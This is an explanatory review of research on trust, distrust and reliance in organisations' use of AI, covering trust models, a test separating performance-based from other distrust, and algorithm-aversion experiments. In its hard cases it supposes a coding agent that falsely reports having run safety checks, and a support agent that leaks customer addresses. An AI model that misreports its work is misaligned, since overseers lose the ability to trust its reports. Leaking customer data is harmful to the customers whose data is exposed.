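# Distrust in AI systems and how it shapes organisations' reliance on AI decisions

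## Trust, distrust and reliance

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to support decisions that people used to make alone, such as which patient a doctor should see first, which loan to approve or which insurance claim to check again. The system produces a score, label or recommendation, and somebody decides what to do with it. Quite often they ignore it. Some organisations have tested the system and found that it makes too many mistakes, while others hold back from a system with good test results, for reasons that better results would not resolve. Researchers in management, psychology and human–computer interaction study this behaviour using three terms: trust, distrust and reliance. The three are worth distinguishing, although most dictionaries define distrust simply as a lack of trust, and studies of AI have often blurred trust with reliance.

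### Trust

Much of this research starts from a definition of trust between people rather than trust in machines. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Vulnerability is central to this definition because trust is needed only when someone has something to lose. Predictable behaviour is not enough to create trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, but they won't make themselves vulnerable by reporting bad news.

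Mayer and colleagues then asked what makes one party look trustworthy to another, and settled on three qualities that recur in earlier research.

- **Ability** is skill within some particular domain. A company may trust a gifted analyst with its forecasts and still not send that analyst to meet an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the trustee's wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
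- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not qualify. A firm that pursues profit at all costs may never waver, but it has integrity only in the eyes of those who accept that principle.

A person can have some of these qualities and lack others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a would-be mentor who is honest and highly capable but has no attachment to the junior employee. The employee might well hesitate to confess a mistake to that mentor. A mentor who means well but doesn't understand the company could do real damage. People also differ in how readily they trust someone they know nothing about.

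It isn't obvious that any of this applies to software. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to parties whom the trusting person sees as acting with a will of their own. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. An AI system fits neither case well. It has no goodwill toward the loan officer who uses it, but unlike the weather, it has makers who built it for a purpose, and usually a seller.

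Researchers on automation have dealt with this by adapting the list. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) describes how the engineering psychologists Lee and See based trust in automation on performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody developed it). Performance corresponds to ability, process roughly to integrity and purpose roughly to benevolence. Purpose depends on the people behind the system, so the adapted list still involves a human trustee. Trust in an AI system is therefore best understood as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system, or to the party behind it, because one expects it to act well.

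### Distrust

Distrust is a confident expectation of harm or failure that leads a person to guard against it, which is more than the absence of trust. Someone who has never used a chatbot has no particular trust in it, but doesn't distrust it either, because they have no grounds for an opinion. A colleague who asked it for scientific references and got bad ones does distrust it. They expect it to fail, so they avoid it or check everything it produces.

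In *Trust and distrust*, Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) proposed that trust and distrust are two separate attitudes, each running from low to high, and that a person can hold a good deal of both towards the same party. They also distinguished low trust, which shows up as passivity and hesitation, from high distrust, which shows up as fear, cynicism and watchfulness.

Some experimental work fits the theory. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017), in *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust*, describe a study of online shops by Ou and Sia, who argued that useful photography tips on a camera seller's website would build trust, while a site without such tips would arouse no suspicion. Broken links on the payment page would do the reverse: they make customers wary, but nobody gives a shop credit for links that work. The results supported them, in that different features of a site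 drove trust and distrust. (One of the three reviewers who report this is the lead author of the 1998 theory, so theirs is not a neutral survey of the field.)

The opposing view is that trust and distrust are two ends of one scale. Its best-known defenders are the same Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who returned to the subject in 2007. Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill, in a paper also titled *Trust and distrust*, report the argument of Schoorman and his co-authors that trust is always specific to a task, so mixed feelings about one person can be explained without a second attitude. One can trust a colleague to produce excellent research and dread letting the same colleague present it to senior executives. Schoorman and his co-authors thought that high trust and high distrust towards someone in general were unlikely to last together. They also pointed out that the separate models of trust and distrust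 drawn up by other researchers were identical apart from the labels.

This is a good reply, and it answers some of the favourite examples of those who treat trust and distrust as separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues describe a user who happily lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks its references, as an example of high trust together with high distrust. The example fits a single scale just as well if the user's trust is high for poems and low for references.

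Saunders and colleagues examined whether trust and distrust are separate and whether one person can feel both at once. They asked 56 employees of two British local authorities undergoing reorganisation to sort cards naming feelings, including "trusting" and "distrustful", by how strongly they felt each, and then interviewed them about their choices. The card sorting gave little support to the idea that trust and distrust coexist in one person, though it suggested that they could be separate. In the interviews, employees associated them with different expectations and behaviour.

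The largest test involving AI came out of a check on a questionnaire. In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a twelve-item scale of trust in automation, which has become the scale that AI researchers use most. Seven items express trust and five express suspicion or wariness. Jian, Bisantz and Drury found an almost perfect negative correlation between answers to the two groups (about −.95) and concluded that the scale measured one thing. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores on the five negative items and average all twelve.

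Scharowski and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In each pair, one system behaved well and the other badly. The bad chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The researchers then compared two statistical models of the answers, one in which a single attitude underlies all twelve items and one in which two related attitudes do.

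| | One attitude | Two attitudes | Mark of a good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index | .887 | .952 | .95 or more |
| Root mean square error of approximation | .157 | .103 | below .06 |

The two-attitude model did clearly better, though it still missed the usual standard on the second measure. Trust and distrust correlated strongly, at −.70, but this was far from −.95. Even −.70 probably makes the one-scale view look stronger than it is, because it pools good and bad videos, and a bad video lowers trust and raises distrust at the same time. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of around −.5 among people who watched the same video. Positive feelings also correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, these two correlations would be the same size.

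Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge a serious problem with the questionnaire, which is that all the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively. People sometimes misread or skim past negative items, and that alone can produce a second factor in the statistics, as other researchers have found with usability questionnaires. The result is therefore good evidence against averaging the twelve answers into one score, but weaker evidence that people hold two separate attitudes.

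Whether trust and distrust are opposites matters to managers. Guo and colleagues explain that if they are opposites, whatever builds trust also removes distrust, but if they are separate, an organisation that rebuilds trust may still have distrust to deal with. Distrust can be defined as more than missing trust without treating the two as separate attitudes. On a middle view, they lie on one scale with a neutral stretch between them. The newcomer to the chatbot is in that stretch, and the disappointed colleague is at the distrust end. Only the strictest one-scale view, which counts any lack of trust as distrust, treats them as the same. The difference has practical consequences because the newcomer may need only some experience of the system, while the colleague already has some and drew a conclusion from it.

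Distrust can be useful. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that designers who aim only to raise trust solve half the problem. More trust helps when people ignore a good system, but not when they follow a system's mistakes. Those people need a reason to stop and check, and a moderate amount of distrust gives them one.

### Reliance

The 1,485 participants watched videos and gave ratings, so none of them had to rely on anything. Reliance is a behaviour. A person relies on an AI system when its output settles or influences a decision, whatever that person feels about the system.

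Mayer and colleagues separated the willingness to take a risk from the act of taking it. They proposed that people weigh their trust in the other party against the risk they see in the situation, and act only if the trust is greater. The same level of trust can therefore lead a doctor to accept an AI system's advice on scheduling and reject its advice on surgery. They also noted that people cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, or when someone will punish misconduct. A benefits clerk whose manager counts every departure from the computer's recommendations will follow them, so an observer would record complete reliance even though the clerk might distrust all of them.

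More reliance is not always better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the usual terms. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly.

Appropriate reliance is hard to observe from final decisions alone. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right nine times in ten will make correct decisions 90% of the time, but will also accept every error, without having told good recommendations from bad. If the officer had already reached the same correct answer before seeing the recommendation, their agreement with the system is little evidence of reliance. Most experiments therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. When the person was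 wrong at first and the AI was right, researchers count how often the person switched, and a failure to switch is under-reliance. When the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, they count how often the person held firm, and a failure to hold firm is over-reliance.

A survey answer about trust gives an overall impression of a system, but people rely on it case by case. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them, and that others must use a system they don't much trust. Survey answers also leave out factors that Mayer and colleagues thought would affect whether people act on their trust, such as the stakes and the available alternatives. Yet Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI do so by questionnaire. If 70% of staff say in a survey that they trust a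 new tool, that is decent evidence of how they feel, but poor evidence of how many of its recommendations they follow, let alone whether they follow the right ones.

Experiments that measure behaviour often don't test professionals. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online crowd workers. These participants had no professional reputation to lose and no patient or borrower to answer to, so an underwriter or a radiologist may behave differently.

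### What an organisation decides

So far the one who trusts has been a single person. Mayer and colleagues limited their model to one specific party trusting another, and said that trust across a whole social system lay beyond it. An organisation that considers an AI system has at least four separate things to decide:

1. Whether to adopt the system at all.
2. How much authority to delegate to it. It may only advise, or act once a person approves, or act alone.
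3. When staff may override it, meaning that they make a decision that departs from its recommendation.
4. When to withdraw it from use.

Usually no one person makes all four. Guo and colleagues describe a manufacturer whose purchasing, production and finance departments all deal with the same supplier and may well disagree about it. They add that in an alliance between firms, sales staff may focus on the benefits and lawyers on the risks. They also note that distrust can become part of an organisation's structure, in the form of auditors, quality inspectors and penalty clauses. An approval step for an AI system can work the same way, and may remain in place after the people who were worried about the system have left.

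In a hypothetical hospital, the board adopts a tool for flagging urgent chest X-rays because of its test results. The clinical safety committee is warier and lets the tool suggest the order of the queue but not set it. The senior radiologists constantly override the tool, while the night staff, who are short of time, accept nearly everything it suggests. The data protection officer has no view on its accuracy but wants it removed because of where the vendor stores the images. "The hospital distrusts the tool" could refer to the committee's rule, the radiologists' overrides or the officer's objection, but it would be false of the board. The night staff's acceptance rate shows that they rely on the tool, but not whether they trust it.

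## Telling performance failures from other failures

Performance-based distrust rests on the system's measured errors at its task. Non-performance distrust would remain if the measured score improved and nothing else changed. The hospital's data protection officer would object to the X-ray tool just as much if it became more accurate. The senior radiologists might object less, if they override it because it misses collapsed lungs. An organisation that mistakes one kind of distrust for the other can waste a lot of money, for example by retraining a model when its staff object to the vendor, or by commissioning an ethics review of a model that is just inaccurate.

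### Two earlier divisions

Researchers drew similar distinctions long before today's AI systems existed. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguished performance (what a machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). They counted the machine's past record as part of performance, and thought that operators tend to trust a process if they can understand it and it seems suited to the situation. Purpose also includes whether people are using the machine as its designers intended. People draw conclusions about one of these from another. A nurse who has watched an infusion pump deliver the right dose for a year will probably assume that its mechanism is sound without having looked inside.

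In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, Sitkin and Roth (1993) wrote about organisations and their employees, not machines. To explain why formal rules and contracts often fail to restore trust, they proposed that trust has two dimensions: reliability at a specific task, and value congruence, the match between one party's values and another's. In Guo and colleagues' account of the theory, a failure confined to one task only violates trust, while a breach of fundamental values creates distrust, which spreads from one context to the next. A company might stop giving urgent orders to a supplier that delivers late, but it would stop giving any orders to one that forges safety certificates.

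Both divisions separate skill at the task from everything else. In a table of fourteen earlier accounts of trust, Lee and See matched Sitkin and Roth's reliability to performance and value congruence to purpose. Thirteen of the accounts include something Lee and See classed as performance, and all fourteen include something they classed differently. So the idea that people want more than competence from those they trust is old and widely shared, at least among the authors Lee and See chose.

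Lee and See's division includes process, which has no counterpart in Sitkin and Roth's. Suppose a lender's model is accurate, and its makers are decent people who share the lender's values, but nobody can say why it refused a particular applicant. Lee and See would class this as a problem of process, but it fits none of Sitkin and Roth's categories.

Purpose and value congruence don't quite match either. An insurer might buy a claims tool designed to reject as many claims as the law allows. Using it that way fits the designers' intent but seriously conflicts with the values of a claims handler who thinks the aim is wrong. Lee and See also classed integrity, which concerns principles, under process. A system that breaks a company's rules could therefore count as a process failure for them and a value failure for Sitkin and Roth.

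Sitkin and Roth argued that doubts about reliability stay with one task, while doubts about values spread to all tasks. This may be roughly right for people but is less obviously right for software. A bank could object on principle to a model that uses postcodes in lending but accept fraud alerts from the same model. Repeated errors can also raise doubts about values. *Why Institutional Trust Breaks Down and How to Rebuild It*, an article from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports later work by Sitkin and Long in which people often forgive an institution's lapses in reliability, but start to suspect that it doesn't share their values when the lapses look systemic.

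Sitkin and Roth would not apply the word "distrust" to a hospital's reaction to an inaccurate tool. Guo and colleagues cite the political scientist Russell Hardin for the similar view that someone who doubts a partner's competence but not their intentions merely lacks trust. They also cite contrary research by Cho, in which low competence did more to create distrust than high competence did to build trust. A hospital that confidently expects a tool to miss collapsed lungs, and so checks every image, is guarding against harm, so it seems strained to withhold the word "distrust" because nobody meant harm.

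Both divisions are too broad to sort the reasons organisations give for hesitating to use AI. Non-performance distrust takes at least four forms. The table lists them alongside performance-based distrust and the two older schemes.

| Kind of distrust | What it rests on | Place in Lee and See | Place in Sitkin and Roth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-based | Measured errors at the task | Performance | Reliability |
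| Value-based | Outputs or conduct that breach the organisation's values or rules | Process or purpose | Value congruence |
| Process-based | Decisions that nobody can explain, check or answer for | Process | None |
| Source-based | The people, firm or state behind the system | Purpose | Value congruence |
| Measurement distrust | Doubt that a test score predicts behaviour in use | None of its own | None of its own |

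Recent work on AI has mostly kept a two-way split. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews a model that separates performance trust from moral trust, which means regarding the system as ethical and sincere. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, divides measures of trustworthiness into technical ones, such as accuracy, robustness and safety, and "axiological" ones, meaning ethical and legal. Which side matters more seems to depend on the system. Everett and colleagues cite a study of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps, and morality was for autonomous killer drones.

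The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". A company that averages the answers will learn that its staff have doubts about a tool, but not whether they doubt its reliability or its integrity.

### The working test

Distrust is performance-based if a higher measured score, with nothing else changed, would remove the reason for it. Otherwise, it is non-performance distrust.

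The measured score is whatever number the organisation uses to judge the system at its task, such as the share of urgent X-rays that a tool flags. "Nothing else changed" means that the vendor, the handling of data, the explanations or lack of them, and the test all stay the same. The score should rise to a level that the organisation would accept for the task, not to perfection. A perfect system would make no errors against anybody, so many complaints would disappear automatically, and a manager would learn nothing from this about a real system.

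The question also concerns the reason for an objection, rather than how the person feels about the system. Everett and colleagues report that people see an AI system as more trustworthy when its performance or morality increases. Excellent results might well make the data protection officer view the X-ray tool more favourably, but the images would still be on the same server, so the reason for the objection would remain.

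A better performance score can be a reason to trust a system less. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) discusses weapons that find and strike targets. The principle of proportionality in the law of war will often forbid a strike because of the civilians nearby, even when the weapon could easily destroy its target. One system may hit more targets than another because it carries out strikes it should withhold. A higher hit rate should therefore add to the worries of a commander who already doubts that the system will withhold them.

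### Hard cases

A screening tool can be accurate overall and still be biased. Suppose a company uses one to screen 1,000 job applicants, 800 men and 200 women. The tool sorts 760 of the men correctly (95%) and 140 of the women (70%), so its overall accuracy is 90%. An updated version sorts all the men correctly but still only 140 of the women. Overall accuracy rises to 94%, but the gap in accuracy between men and women grows from 25 percentage points to 30. Anyone who distrusted the tool because it treated women worse has at least as much reason to distrust the new version.

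This case is still mixed, because the women's complaint is partly about errors. The company could close the gap by measuring the tool's accuracy for women separately and raising it from 70% to 95%. That remedy fails if the company trained the tool to predict which applicants its managers used to hire, and those managers passed over women. A more accurate tool would then reproduce the managers' prejudice more closely, and the distrust would be purely value-based.

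If a law firm's only worry about a chatbot is that 4% of its citations are false, cutting that rate to 0.1% might well remove the worry. But many people see invented facts as worse than errors. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, labelled unreliability, incompetence and deception separately, and gave hallucination, the usual name for such inventions, as an example of deception. Everett and colleagues likewise connect chatbots' reputation for "lying" with sincerity rather than ability.

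A chatbot's invented answers can cause a problem separate from poor performance, whether or not a chatbot can lie. A lawyer may object that the answers sound equally confident whether they are true or invented, and never include "I don't know". Higher accuracy would make the inventions rarer but no easier to spot, and a lawyer who meets them less often may stop checking. Lawyers may object to the errors, the misplaced confidence or both, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

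**An accurate agent that leaks customer data.** An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks itself, such as answering customers and issuing refunds. Suppose a shop scores its agent on the share of requests it resolves correctly, and that share rises from 92% to 99%. If the agent also sometimes pastes one customer's address into another's email, it will keep doing so despite the higher score. Distrust caused by these leaks is purely value-based as long as the shop leaves leaks out of the score.

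A system can deceive its user while finishing the task. For example, a coding agent might write a program that works but falsely tell the user that it ran the safety checks. Its task score is perfect. The user's distrust starts as value-based, but it tends to spread to the measurements, because any score that depends on the agent's own reports is now suspect. The case therefore combines two forms of non-performance distrust, and performance-based distrust arises only if the program later fails.

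A vendor reports 97% accuracy, but the hospital's doctors think the test cases were too easy. Raising the score to 99% on the same cases would not reassure them, so the working test classes their distrust as non-performance. Their underlying worry is still about performance, because they fear ordinary errors. Credible evidence of good performance would fully satisfy them, but it would not satisfy the data protection officer.

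### Is every failure a performance failure?

The shop could easily have counted leaks. This suggests an objection to the whole distinction, which runs as follows:

1. An organisation distrusts a system because of something the system does or might do.
2. The organisation can count anything that a system does.
3. Whatever it can count, it can include in the score.
4. A high enough score on a measure that included everything unwanted would leave no reason for distrust.

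It follows that all distrust is performance-based, and that "non-performance" describes only the gaps in a badly written measure.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes the related argument that people should defer to an AI system only if it has proved reliable, suits the subject and is open about its limits. It treats opaque training data, a poor track record and repeated biases alike, as reasons to doubt the system's outputs. This is a sensible account of when to believe an output, but an organisation may have other reasons not to use it. A bank, for example, might be quite sure that a model's predictions are correct but refuse to act on them because the model drew on data that the bank had promised its customers not to use.

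The objection is right that organisations can count a great deal of misconduct. If the shop adds leaks to the score, a fall in leaks becomes an improvement in measured performance. The line between the two kinds of distrust therefore moves whenever someone changes the measure. The working test still applies, because it refers to the score in use. Knowing that a complaint falls outside that score is useful because engineers working to raise the score have little reason to fix what it leaves out.

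Including something in a score also means deciding how much it counts, and measurement can't determine that. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem for systems that decide whether to trust people, for instance with a loan. Suppose an applicant will repay with probability *p*, a default costs *D*, and refusing a reliable borrower costs *R*. The expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D* for approving the loan and *p* × *R* for refusing it, so the lender should approve when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *R*).

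If a lender considers a default nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it will lend only to applicants with more than a 90% chance of repaying, so it will refuse one with an 80% chance. If it considers a default only three times as bad, the threshold falls to 75% and the same applicant gets the loan. Two lenders can therefore make identical predictions but different decisions, because they disagree about how bad it is to turn away someone who would have repaid. Any score that combines both kinds of mistake depends on a judgement about how bad each one is.

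Knowles and colleagues think this may explain why much of the public distrusts AI even where it outperforms human decision-makers. A lender's accounts show defaults but mostly omit wrongful refusals, so lenders build systems that readily classify applicants as likely to default, and people fear being misjudged. Knowles and colleagues present this as a novel theory in exploratory work, so it is better treated as an illustration of the weighting problem than as an established cause of public distrust.

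Some rules cannot be weighed against other results. If a hospital forbids its staff to share patient records, correctly sorting 500 X-rays does not make up for sharing one record. Its engineers could give a shared record an unlimited penalty in the score, but that would only restate the rule.

The objection's weakest premise is its first, that distrust always concerns what the system does. If two systems gave the same output for every input, but a hospital ran one on its own computers and a company that also sells data to insurers ran the other, patients might reasonably distrust only the company's. A defender of the objection can reply that these patients are worried about future performance, because the company might alter its system later. This reply accounts for the fear of tampering, but not for a patient who wants a named person to answer for a refusal of treatment, because that is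 a demand on the people around the system. The objection therefore works well against many cases of value-based distrust, but rather poorly against source-based or process-based distrust.

### Can anyone distrust a machine?

Philosophers raise a different objection, since many of them separate trust from reliance. In a University of St Andrews summary of Katherine Hawley's work, the examples of reliance are people relying on chairs to hold them up and on buses to run to the timetable. Hawley thought that misplaced trust warrants feeling betrayed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Someone whose chair collapses may be hurt and annoyed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the chair.

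Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applied this kind of distinction to AI. Extended to distrust, the argument has four steps:

1. Trust and distrust are appropriate only towards parties that have motives or commitments and can answer for what they do.
2. AI systems have no motives or commitments and cannot answer for anything.
3. People can therefore rely on an AI system or decline to, but they can't properly trust or distrust it.
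4. What they call distrust of the system is either a mistake or distrust of the people behind it.

*In AI We Trust* accepts that AI meets the conditions of "rational" accounts of trust, which are about expecting good results, but argues that trust in this sense is just reliance. It also warns that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it.

One reply to Ryan is that people do treat AI systems as things to trust. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is good evidence that psychologists have trust in AI to study, but it doesn't answer Ryan, since people could all be mistaken in treating AI this way.

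Distrust can be understood as a confident expectation of harm that leads someone to guard against it. In this sense, the shop can distrust its agent even if the agent has no will, because the shop expects it to leak addresses and so checks the agent's emails. "Declining to rely on it" doesn't fully describe this attitude, since a shop might also decline to rely on an agent it thought safe but too expensive. Philosophers can reserve the word "distrust" for cases of possible betrayal, but they will still need another word for the shop's attitude to the agent.

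Even if only something with a will can be trusted, some machines may qualify. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". It is an open question whether a system that plans and pursues goals is an artificial agent in Jones's sense.

Distrust of an AI system is often really distrust of those who made or deployed it, which is called source-based distrust. But people can also distrust a system while trusting its makers. A company may think that its supplier is honest and careful and still expect the supplier's agent to give false reports, since careful developers don't always get the behaviour they want. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, concluded from their review of the literature that trust in AI is not simply a proxy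 for trust in its developers, although it depends partly on the organisation behind the system. They also found evidence that losing trust in an algorithm can lead people to lose trust in that organisation, which would make little sense if the two were the same attitude.

Directing the distrust at the people behind an AI system also raises a difficulty for anyone who follows Hawley. The party behind the system is usually a company, and Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, explains that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups too, because the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't apply to them. On that view, customers would have to distrust particular individuals, whom they may be unable to identify. Jones, by contrast, counted firms and government bodies as having wills.

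None of these replies refutes Ryan's warning about responsibility. When an agent leaks an address, somebody chose to deploy it, and saying "we no longer trust the agent" is a poor substitute for finding out who. But the working test doesn't depend on settling the philosophical dispute. A manager who prefers not to speak of distrusting software can still ask whether a better score would remove the reason for not relying on it, and will sort the cases the same way.

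### Distrust of a system that works as designed

Lee and See defined distrust as trust that falls short of what a machine can do, and said it led people to leave useful machines unused. By that definition, distrust is always a mistake. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that distrust can be correct, and even desirable, when a system does exactly what its designers intended and passes every check.

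Paaßen and colleagues challenge an assumption that seems to underlie official lists of requirements for trustworthy AI, such as the European Union's guidelines, which cover robustness, privacy, transparency and several other properties. The assumption is that people will trust a system once it meets the requirements. Paaßen and colleagues doubt that people come to trust systems this way, and argue that the assumption ignores the question of whether they should.

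Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates a person's risk of future illness. Independent agencies have certified it, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. In their view, a customer could justifiably distrust the system on three possible grounds: the insurer makes money by overestimating risks, the customer can't see how the system arrives at its scores, and perhaps no machine should make decisions with such high stakes.

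The profit motive is the most debatable of these grounds, because Paaßen and colleagues hold that it could justify distrust even if the insurer never overcharges anyone. If auditors repeatedly found no overcharging, the motive would be a reason to continue the audits, but hardly a reason to expect to be cheated. The other two grounds would still justify distrust no matter how many audits found nothing wrong.

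In the example, some customers really are likely to fall ill, and the more accurately the system identifies them, the more they pay, so they can expect an accurate system to harm them. If a clinic used the same scores to offer these people early treatment, most of them would have no complaint. This fits Paaßen and colleagues' claim that distrust is a stance towards a particular use of a system in a particular social setting, not a property of the system.

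Paaßen and colleagues develop the contrast using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which is possible damage from one's own decision, and danger, which is possible damage from outside. The insurer takes a risk by adopting the scoring system, while its customers, who had no say, face a danger. Luhmann connected trust only with risk, so they conclude that on this view asking the customers to trust the system is meaningless. An organisation can be in either position: a hospital that buys an X-ray tool takes a risk, but a hospital whose budget depends on a government algorithm is in much the same position as the insurer's customers.

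Not all distrust is well founded. Paaßen and colleagues say that distrust of one thing always depends on trust in something else, and that it should be judged by what it depends on. A doctor who rejects an AI diagnosis because it conflicts with long experience of the disease has good grounds for distrust. So does a computer scientist who knows no medicine but recognises a flaw in the image that could have caused a wrong diagnosis. Many people lack such knowledge, and some who have it must follow the system anyway because their employer requires it.

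Paaßen and colleagues also address the worry that healthy distrust will keep useful systems out of use. They count unreasoned unease as part of healthy distrust, which makes the worry stronger, because an institution could wait a very long time for everybody to get over it. They answer that the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft involving AI justifies a delay in many current cases, while people learn about a proposed use and decide whether they want it. This is persuasive for the insurer's scoring system, where a delay does customers little harm. It is less persuasive for an X-ray tool that would get patients with collapsed lungs seen sooner, because the delay harms those patients. Paaßen and colleagues don't say how a hospital should tell when it has deliberated for long enough.

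## Distrust that comes from measured errors

A company that distrusts an AI system only because of its errors can calculate how closely to monitor it. The calculation is simple, but people's reactions to errors rarely match its result.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an AI system reads a company's incoming invoices, and an employee can check each one before payment. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, and *p* the probability that the system misreads an invoice. Paying without a check costs *p* × *L* on average, so the company should skip the check when *p* × *L* is less than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *c* / *L*.

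If a check costs 6 euros and an uncaught error costs 500 euros, checking saves money only when the error rate is above 6/500, or 1.2%. Checking 1,000 invoices costs 6,000 euros. A system with a 1% error rate makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 invoices, which cost about 5,000 euros, so it is cheaper to let them through. At an error rate of 2%, the mistakes cost about 10,000 euros, so it is cheaper to check.

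The threshold is lower when errors cost more. If an error on a large invoice costs 50,000 euros, the threshold for large invoices is 0.012%. The company might reasonably check every large invoice and none of the small ones, even though the same system reads both.

A single error is weak evidence about the error rate *p*. A system with a 1% error rate has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 100 invoices, so a manager who sees one shouldn't conclude that the rate is above the threshold. A week without errors is also weak evidence, because the company would need about 250 error-free invoices in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.2%.

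The rule assumes that a check catches every error. If employees catch only half of them, a check is worth half as much and the threshold doubles to 2.4%. The rule also covers only whether to check the system, not whether to replace it. Replacing it makes sense only if whoever does the job instead makes fewer or less serious mistakes, and people often get this comparison wrong.

### How people react to errors they see

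The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), named after people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In the first of its five studies, 361 people used application data to predict how well former business students had done. Some participants first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, with the true result after each one. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves, a third saw both sets side by side, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's in ten further rounds, at a dollar for each forecast close to the true result.

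People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Rejecting the model cost them money, since in the first study its forecasts would have earned a participant $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participant's own.

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group but 2.49 among people who had seen its results. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants made larger errors than the model, but seeing their own errors had less effect on their confidence.

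It was reasonable to lose some confidence in this model, since its forecasts missed by about 23 percentiles on average, but it was a mistake to prefer a human forecaster who missed by about 27. Three of the studies concerned business students. In the other two, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The model made only about half as much error as people did on this task, yet most participants who had seen it perform still bet on themselves. In one of these two studies, the effect of seeing the model perform was not statistically significant among participants who had seen it outperform the human forecaster. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, so some of the aversion may be attachment to one's own judgement.

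*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a more recent paper by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These mistakes put people off an algorithm more than equally large ones that were harder to spot. This held for both a predictive model and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in a reasoning task. One experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study, and the results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there too.

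Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that participants avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that made the same one. This suggests the aversion is less a prejudice against machines than a general way of judging competence. This way of judging can still mislead an organisation. A law firm might abandon a contract tool that misspells a client's name and keep one that occasionally misreads a termination clause, because the misspelling is much easier to notice.

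In some experiments, people react too weakly to the number of errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant saw ten demonstrations, with one, three or five errors in total. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned $0.50. The table compares the average bids with what participants could expect to win if the tool succeeded as often as it had in the demonstrations.

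| Errors seen in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants bid low even for the best tool, but this doesn't prove excessive distrust, because they had to write the instructions themselves and may have expected to do it badly. The small differences between the bids are harder to explain this way. Expected winnings fell by 20 cents between the best and worst tools, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Even someone who expected to write bad instructions half the time should have lowered their bid by 10 cents.

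Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was about a cent and not statistically significant. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding about blatant mistakes, because errors on hard diagrams were probably about as obvious as errors on easy ones. Participants saw the intended diagram and the tool's attempt each time, and then a summary of the results.

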